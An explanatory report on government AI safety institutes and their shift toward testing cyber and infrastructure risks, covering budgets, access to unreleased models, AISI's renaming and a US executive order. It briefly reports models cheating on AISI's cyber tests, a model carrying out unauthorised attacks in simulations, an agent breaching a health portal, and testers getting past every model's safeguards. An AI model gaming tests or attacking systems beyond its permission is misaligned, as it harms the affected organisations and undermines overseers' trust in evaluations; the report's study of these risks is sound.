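# Cybersecurity and infrastructure resilience as priorities of AI safety institutes

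## AI safety institutes and the basics of cyber security

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own at the same time. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia followed over the next two years, while the European Union gave similar work to a new AI Office. The British institute listed cyber security, the protection of computers and networks against intruders, among its subjects from the beginning. By 2026, much of the testing that the institutes published was about hacking.

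Hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. An AI model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it, and the model's developer cannot easily tell the two users apart. The stakes are highest in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, health and finance whose failure would seriously harm a country.

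### What an institute can and cannot do

The UK government's founding document for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation here is a structured test in which testers might give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or try to get past its refusal to help with an attack. The government argued that it should run evaluations itself because developers' own tests followed no common standard and outsiders could not verify the results. It added that tests touching on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

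The same document states that the institute "is not a regulator", takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and does not certify any system as safe. Companies share information with it voluntarily. If its testers find that a model is dangerous, they can only tell the developer, ministers, allied governments and the public. The institute cannot license or block models, or fine their makers.

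Australia also separates testing from enforcement. Its institute monitors, tests and advises, while existing regulators remain responsible for harms in their own fields, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In November 2026, ministers announced a dedicated AI regulator after an agent built by the US company OpenAI breached a government health-statistics portal. (An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal.) The regulator would punish companies that break mandatory security rules or refuse independent checks, and the institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government had not yet set the penalties.

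The EU AI Office is the exception among the bodies compared here. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, working through the Office, can demand information from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

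Other governments can also block models, but they use powers that their AI safety institutes do not hold. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and that Anthropic suspended access for everyone in response. The legal basis for the order was export control, which is not a power of the US institute.

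### The main institutes and their network

The budget figures below come from Merchant and from Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*. A dash marks a body that neither of them covers.

| | Present name | Founded | Budget | On cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (AISI); "Safety" until February 2025 | November 2023 | £66 million a year | Put help with cyber crime among its first subjects for testing |
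| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 | Announced November 2023 | – | Has the task of testing frontier models for cyber risks with national security agencies |
| European Union | European AI Office | Early 2024 | – | The EU code of practice for general-purpose models names cyber offence as a systemic risk |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | – | Makes security against attack one heading of its evaluation guide |
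| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | About A$11 million a year | Joined international tests of cyber threats from agents |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$10 million a year | Advises evaluators to withhold sensitive cyber test data |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | – | Joined the same tests as Singapore |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | A$7.5 million a year | Joined the same tests; works with the country's signals intelligence agency |

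All eight belong to a ten-member network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The other two members are France and Kenya. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI hosted the meeting, according to its parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). China is not a member, although it is the only country besides the United States that develops frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

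The network runs joint tests and tries to make its members' results comparable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, which was finished around its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, keep settings and scoring consistent between testers, and draw out a model's full ability, which a badly prepared test will understate. Canada's institute added a paper on a problem that is especially acute in cyber testing. Evaluators earn trust by publishing their methods, but published hacking exercises can help attackers, and they can also leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. The institute proposes being open about a test's purpose and method while withholding the dangerous details.

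### Money and access

The members' budgets are very unequal. By Merchant's figures, AISI's yearly budget is nearly eighteen times that of Australia's institute. The gap is set to widen. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, roughly eight times what Australia has allotted its institute for four years. Even AISI's budget is small compared with what AI companies spend. Weatherall puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 at US$19 billion, more than 200 times AISI's annual budget.

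Australia's institute has a remit broad enough for a much larger body. Its head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both harms that already affect Australians and the risks of the most advanced models, Weatherall reports. The institute's first publication, in August 2026, was a study of interacting AI agents that its parent department had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an outside body, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

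The difference in access to unreleased models matters at least as much as the difference in money. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and offered it first to the US government and a small group of mostly American firms. AISI had a chance to test it. Australian organisations gained access only in later expansions, Merchant notes. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, eventually negotiated access to look for weaknesses. The delay handicaps defenders because others can search for flaws in the meantime.

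*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues that a bigger budget would have given the Australian institute earlier access to new models. It attributes AISI's early access to its funding and asks for up to A$100 million a year for the Australian institute. Merchant would rather narrow the institute's mission to national security evaluations, reasoning that general testing capacity is no longer scarce, while few countries have both Washington's trust and a large cyber workforce, and that Australia is spending A$9.9 billion over ten years on the Signals Directorate's capabilities.

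Events in autumn 2026 support Merchant's emphasis on Washington. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). AISI was the best funded of the institutes whose budgets Merchant and Weatherall compare, and it had agreements with the leading American developers, but its access still depended on the goodwill of a foreign government. Funding probably helps an institute make good use of the models it receives, but it does not guarantee access to them.

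### How an intrusion unfolds

Understanding the institutes' cyber tests requires knowing what an attacker has to do. Security specialists use detailed catalogues of attackers' methods. The best known, MITRE's ATT&CK, groups these methods under more than a dozen aims. For this section, five simple stages are enough to describe an attack.

1. Finding a way in. The intruder looks for a door: a stolen password, an employee who opens a malicious attachment, or a flaw in a program that faces the internet. Most such flaws are already public and have a fix that someone failed to install. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is a zero-day, and it is valuable because no fix exists yet.
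2. Gaining privileges. The first foothold is usually an ordinary account that can do little. The intruder looks for a mistake in the machine's set-up, or for a stored password, that gives an administrator's rights.
3. Moving between machines. The computer that was easiest to enter rarely holds what the intruder wants. From there the intruder maps the network and uses passwords and trusted connections to reach other machines.
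4. Reaching the target. This may be a customer database, the server that holds the backups, or the workstation from which engineers control a plant. The intruder has to recognise it and get past whatever extra protection surrounds it.
5. Stealing or disrupting. The intruder copies data out, encrypts it for ransom, deletes it, or sends commands to equipment.

Real intrusions loop back and skip steps, and a criminal gang may buy the first stage ready-made from another. But an attacker usually has to complete several stages, so success at one is weak evidence that the whole attack would succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an 80% chance of success at each of the five stages and only one try. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per stage, it rises to 77%. Modest gains at each stage can therefore greatly increase the chance of a complete attack.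 Retries improve the attacker's odds, though each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice.

### Office computers and the machines that run the pumps

A water company's office IT handles email, billing, payroll and customer records, while its operational technology (OT) runs the physical equipment. Sensors measure pressure and flow, small industrial computers called controllers start pumps and open valves in response to the readings, and operators watch the process on screens in a control room.

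An office can restart its laptops overnight to install a security update, but a pump controller may run for years without a break, and the operator may have to halt part of the plant to update it. Many controllers were also designed when nobody expected to connect them to anything else, so they carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. The usual fear in a plant is that the process will stop or become dangerous, rather than that data will leak, as in an office.

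Breaking into a utility's office network does not by itself stop its pumps. A well-run utility puts a barrier between that network and the one that controls the pumps, and allows only a few monitored connections across it. The intruder has to find one of those connections and, in effect, start a second intrusion. Someone who gets across still needs to know which controller drives which pump, and which settings would do harm rather than trip an alarm. The controllers keep running their stored programs even if every office computer shuts down, and staff can often work the equipment by hand.

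In practice, some barriers between office networks and control systems work much better than others. Maintenance contractors want remote access, and staff reuse passwords on both sides. In 2015 attackers entered the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors through infected email attachments and spent months collecting passwords. That December they used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by manually closing the breakers.

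A service can also stop when attackers haven't touched its operational technology (OT). In May 2021 criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for five days as a precaution. An "attack on a utility" can therefore mean anything from stolen invoices to a blackout, so the first thing to establish is which network the intruder reached.

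### Two meanings of infrastructure risk

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. People who call AI a risk to these systems may mean either of two things, and *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes both.

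One risk is that attackers use AI against infrastructure. The paper gives the example of Mythos, since models like it could help attackers exploit newly found flaws while hospitals and utilities are still rushing to fix them. The target does not need to use AI itself. A thirty-year-old pumping station is exposed if attackers can reach its network, and the risk depends on how capable the attacker's model is and how quickly the defenders can repair their systems.

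AI built into infrastructure also creates new weaknesses. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and energy companies use it to predict which equipment needs maintenance and to spot unusual events on the grid. An attacker may not need AI to exploit these systems. Someone could corrupt a model's training data or tamper with a component its developer bought from a supplier, and the system might appear to work well while doing something else. These systems can also fail without an attacker. US Department of Energy researchers warned that large general-purpose models can give variable, unpredictable answers in energy applications unless operators take precautions. Many of the energy uses in their paper appear to advise staff rather than operate switches, which limits the damage from a bad answer, but this protection weakens as operators give AI more control.

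The two risks require different tests. A hacking test shows what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether a grid operator's forecasting model will misread a faulty sensor. That requires testing the model in place, with the equipment and people around it. Only a handful of companies build the large models that other products rely on. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector because a flaw in one of these models could affect banks, hospitals and power companies at the same time, and none of them could fix it alone.

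## Britain's institute and the case for putting cyber risk first

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher. At the top of its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) warned that a system approaching human skill at writing software "could increase cybersecurity threats", and that one that became better at modelling biology could increase biological threats.

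Three of the seven people on the Frontier AI Taskforce's first advisory board came from national security, among them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The Taskforce began work on cyber risk with Trail of Bits, a security firm, under Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software. It also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating the social harms of AI models, according to its second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

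At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a similar order of concern. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation important for AI in general. For the most advanced models, they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named disinformation as a risk.

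The institute's founding overview, published the same month, was broader. The UK government listed four subjects for early tests:

- "dual-use" abilities that could help people do harm, with cyber crime as the first example
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and damage to privacy
- the strength of models' own safeguards
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain a system

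Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations and limited its work on misuse to two areas: chemistry and biology, and cyber attack. It dropped large-scale disinformation and help with acquiring weapons, both of which had been on the government's list three months earlier. The institute said it had chosen risks that were significant and plausible, and for which it had the skills or could find a partner who did. The plan still covered social effects, and the paper described an experiment on bias.

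The AI Security Institute published its first test results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. They covered cyber attack, chemistry and biology, agents, and safeguards. The report had no results on bias or any other social effect, although the institute said it was researching how models affect their users. So the published work had already narrowed under the government that founded the institute, nine months before the institute changed its name.

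### The renaming and the research agenda

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start.

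Ten days later, Kyle (2025) claimed in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The claim is wrong about the institute's founding plan, which covered bias, but it is closer to the truth about what the institute had mostly published since.

In 2023 the government had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, but in the institute's new name "security" mainly meant protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm.

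Accounts of the motive differ, though both of the following could be true. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the renaming as part of a turn towards American priorities, and points out that Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign a statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. The timing fits, though Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did the same. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) attributed the renaming to models' clear improvement over the previous 18 months at the skills most relevant to national security.

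*Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the AI Security Institute's fullest statement of its aims. It lists six areas of risk, with cyber misuse first. The others are dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None of the six is about bias or discrimination. The institute said it prioritised risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is best placed to reduce.

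Under the agenda's method for cyber risk, AISI first works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, to identify attacks that could do serious damage. It then asks which skills a model would need to help with such an attack, and builds tests for them. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. Because these often underestimate what a model can do, hacking and AI specialists also work with the model by hand and record the least human help it needs to finish a task. The programme also covers defence, including ways to give defenders better access to powerful models than attackers have.

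### The argument, step by step

AISI's documents contain some of the steps in an argument for putting cyber risk ahead of other subjects, but readers have to infer the rest from what it chose to do.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Hacking skill rises with general coding skill | Stated by the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 |
| The state already has experts and secret intelligence | Stated by the UK government in 2023 and, in softer terms, by the AI Security Institute in 2025 |
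| Success is easy to verify | The AI Security Institute noted the fact in 2024; its use as a reason for priority is a reconstruction |
| Attackers already exist | Reconstruction; AISI takes it for granted |
| Failures in infrastructure spread | AISI names attacks on infrastructure as a danger; the point about spreading is a reconstruction |

There is good evidence that coding and hacking ability are linked. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best models of late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time at software tasks that take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The length of hacking task that a model could finish half the time also rose, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour. Scores in chemistry and biology rose over the same period, so this doesn't prove that one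 skill produces the other. But the work overlaps. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to read and run code, and in its 2024 tests AISI gave models much the same tools for hacking exercises as for ordinary programming. If the link holds, AI companies will make their models better at hacking just by improving the programming ability they sell. That seems the best single reason for an institute to have started work on cyber risk before the danger was visible.

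The state also has real expertise. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director until August 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the UK government's *Adam Beaumont*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he then returned to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, succeeded him. It is less clear how much the early cyber work needed secrets, since its first partner was a private firm and 95 of the 105 hacking exercises in the May 2024 tests were public problems written for school and university students. This step in the argument also leaves open whether an AI institute or the security agencies should do the work, a question that has mattered more in the United States.

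Cyber tests are easy to mark. The 2024 exercises were capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string of text. The string is the same every time, so a program can check it. Chemistry and biology answers were harder to mark. AISI used a model to mark them, and although it rarely passed an answer that human experts had failed, it often disagreed with them about partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the model and the experts was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between human experts.

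The program checks only the string, though, not how the model got it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests. It had also warned in 2024 that capture-the-flag tasks are teaching exercises that may miss the skills that matter most. Cyber tests are easy to mark, which is a sensible reason to begin with them but has no bearing on whether cyber attack is the gravest risk.

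Criminal gangs were making money from ransomware well before AI could help them, whereas very few people have ever tried to build a biological weapon. But these gangs already have tools that work, so researchers need to measure how much AI adds. In AISI's first study of the question, experts at Trail of Bits broke an attack into separate tasks and judged how well models performed each one. They concluded that AI might help a novice with a limited number of them. They did not compare novices who had AI with novices who didn't, and in May 2025 AISI still listed that comparison as future work. The existence of attackers is also a weaker reason to put cyber risk first than it seems, because biased software already exists too, and if harm that is already happening deserves priority, discrimination has at least as strong a claim.

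The last step in the argument concerns how much damage an attack would do. A long power cut also stops water pumps, phone masts and card payments, and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown disrupted fuel supplies along the US East Coast. But crews ended the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 within hours. How far a failure spreads depends on spare capacity, manual controls and the speed of repair, and a hacking test measures none of these. AISI gave attacks on national infrastructure as a reason for its first cyber tests, but neither the results nor its research agenda estimates the likely damage. The argument depends heavily on this step, which has the least evidence in AISI's own work.

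Together, the five steps make a good case for treating cyber risk as one of an institute's first subjects, but they give no reason to drop any other.

### What may have been crowded out

Critics of the agenda can argue that easily measured risks crowd out those that are harder to measure. An institute with limited staff builds tests whose answers are easy to mark. Ministers are impressed by the rising curves in the results, and the funding that follows goes to more tests of the same kind. Harm that accumulates over thousands of decisions about jobs or loans has no single moment of failure to chart, so it can fall off the agenda without anyone deciding that it matters less.

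Some of the evidence fits this account. In 2024 AISI openly let available expertise shape its choice of subjects, and the British government's spending has since favoured security. Of the £621 million in itemised AI funding announced in October 2026, £415 million was for security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

Bias, however, left the agenda because ministers took it off, and better measurement would not have kept it there. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had already produced measurements of bias as clear as any hacking score. In an experiment it described in February 2024, it invented profiles of teenagers and had a model give them career advice as a friend might. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were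 less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time.

Critics objected to that decision in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He told Fortune (2025) that the harms from bias, discrimination and loss of privacy were well established, and that the narrower approach could leave a whole range of them unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) that security and transparency support each other, and that a government that ignores what data goes into AI models lets the largest internet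 platforms decide.

Replying for the government, Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The assurance work is meant to ensure that businesses adopt AI responsibly, and the Challenge supports work on remedies for discrimination. He also wrote that the institute could not ignore risks that come "from the models themselves" or from people who misuse them.

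A division of labour is reasonable in principle, since the harm from a biased model depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses it. But AISI has the access and staff to test new frontier models before release, and supporting remedies is a different job. The government also abolished Kyle's department in 2026 and divided its work between two others, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). Keeping the promise now depends on different ministers.

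AISI's own publications are a better check on the second part of the reply. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 72 posts between the renaming and 26 October 2026. Judging by titles and summaries, about 12 are mainly about cyber risk and about 14 are about alignment (whether a model's aims match what people intend) or control (whether people can restrain a model whose aims don't match). Four are about how AI influences people, including one on a large experiment on political persuasion published in *Science*. Others deal with AI at work, child abuse images and grants for resilience. AISI and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research. Fortune asked Hogarth when the institute changed its name why it no longer worked on loss of control, but the posts and funding suggest that it never stopped.

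All of AISI's posts that are mainly about cyber risk date from 2026. In the ten months after the renaming, it published about seven posts on alignment and control and none mainly about cyber risk, though it took part in a joint international exercise that included cyber threats. The surge in cyber posts came as models became much better at hacking, which suggests that the models' progress drove it more than the new name did. But the number of posts is only a rough measure of effort, because just two are filed under chemistry and biology, a field that AISI tests heavily but publishes little about.

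No post is about bias. AISI did not devote one to it in the year before the renaming either, although a longer post included the experiment on career advice. The reply therefore holds for loss of control and partly for social harm, but the critics were right about bias.

### Working with the companies it tests

On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to look for uses of AI in public services. Another government unit had negotiated the agreement, but it appeared in the same announcement as AISI's new mission.

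The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, responded through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the Taskforce's first cyber work. Khlaaf (2025) was worried mainly about military use. AI companies were starting to sell frontier models for national security work, and these models have their own weaknesses, including the risk that an enemy could extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf welcomed signs that AISI might investigate, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security that would clear such systems before they were ready. Khlaaf argued that the evaluation they need "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

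AISI is not insulated in that sense. It has announced partnerships or joint work with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies give it their unreleased models voluntarily. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes a minister defending the institute in Parliament by saying that developers respect it and "that is why it has early access". The minister meant this as praise, but an institute that needs the companies' goodwill has a reason not to lose it. People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, took a lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA,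 not AISI, but it concerns the same small group of people.

The government argues in its defence that nobody can test an unreleased model without its maker's cooperation. Kyle told Parliament that working with the companies lets the government run scientific tests of new abilities and risks. He is right as long as no law compels access, and the remedy would be to pass one. Onwurah asked the government in September 2026 whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

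AISI has been willing to publish unfavourable findings about the models it tests. In May 2024 it disguised the five models it tested under the names of colours, but by 2026 it was naming them, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It has also said that it found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. These publications count against the charge of superficial scrutiny, at least for the public models that AISI writes about. They are weaker evidence about military uses, Khlaaf's main concern, because AISI publishes only some of its results and withholds those that touch on national security.

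Parliament could in principle examine that selection, but it has had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director that the committee had waited almost two months for an answer to its request to see the institute (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

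## The United States: from a safety institute to testing by security agencies

Britain built its testing around one new institute, while the United States placed its institute inside NIST, a civilian agency of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does not collect secret intelligence. The US institute therefore needed help from intelligence agencies to study risks to national security.

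The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Because infrastructure was listed separately from cybersecurity, the taskforce could study both whether a model could carry out an attack on a power grid and what the attack would do to the grid, but the announcement gave no example of an infrastructure test.

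The first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories. Members were to design tests and assess risks together, and to attack models to find their weaknesses. NIST reported that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The safety institute chaired the group, so a standards body led the work and the security agencies contributed. Eighteen months later an executive order put the security agencies in charge of a new review.

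### CAISI and its agreements with developers

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. His department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate models together with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

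The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's mandate favours cyber risk, because a tester can show that a model broke into a practice network but cannot show in the same way that a future model will escape control. The mandate therefore pushed CAISI towards the same easily measured subjects that AISI had drifted into.

CAISI had little money for the job. In the 2024 budget, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute, less than an eighth of what AISI receives in a year. Critics can reasonably doubt that CAISI can keep up with several developers that each release new models every few months.

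Anthropic and OpenAI had let the institute test unreleased models since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), CAISI would run the tests in classified environments, and its director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

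The department then removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* predicted that people on both sides of the debate would take this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned the idea of early access because foreign spies might try to steal the models from the government. Deleting a web page does not cancel an agreement, and the deletion alone is weak evidence of disagreement. But by June the Wall Street Journal was reporting an open dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

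### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order followed the release of test results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which alarmed officials in April 2026. President Trump was due to sign a version in May but called off the ceremony. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

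*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a four-step review process.

1. **The benchmark.** The agencies build a classified set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model". They share results with developers "as appropriate".
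2. **The decision.** The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
3. **Government access.** The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the model during that time.
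4. **Early access for partners.** The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to release its model to the public.

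The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order as written would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers. The order gives NIST only a consulting role in designing the process and leaves it off the list of those the NSA director must consult about a particular model. It does not mention CAISI.

A developer that disagrees with a decision can do little about it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no deadline for the government to reply. The developer may not see the evidence either, because it is classified.

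A separate part of the order, on defence, told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI can now find flaws faster than software maintainers can fix them, and several teams scanning the same program may overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes to release first. The order also told CISA to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

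### What has taken effect

The White House launched the clearinghouse first, on 14 July 2026, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It brings together the White House, the Treasury, the Defense Department, CISA, open-source software groups and infrastructure companies, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them.

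The Treasury's leading role is hard to explain on technical grounds, because its main experience of cyber defence is with banks, whereas CISA works with every sector and already runs programmes for handling software flaws. SC Media reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's programmes. Money is another problem because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A weakly staffed clearinghouse could also do harm, because a list of unfixed flaws in the nation's software would be an attractive target for foreign hackers.

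*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Even that would be useful to a water company with one security engineer and hundreds of updates to install.

The administration finished the framework for reviewing models by its deadline of 1 August and then declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously after the White House briefed them on 4 August.

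According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either phrase. Officials store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them, and log who does. Several officials take part in each review, so no single office is in charge. The White House encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, since test results from an early version may be a poor guide to the finished product.

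The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model after release or withdraw it. If checks before release are useful, they are more useful for open-weight models. The exclusion does protect smaller developers and researchers from delay, and no American framework could have compelled Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, to take part.

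In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, whose access the White House had reportedly tried to delay in September.

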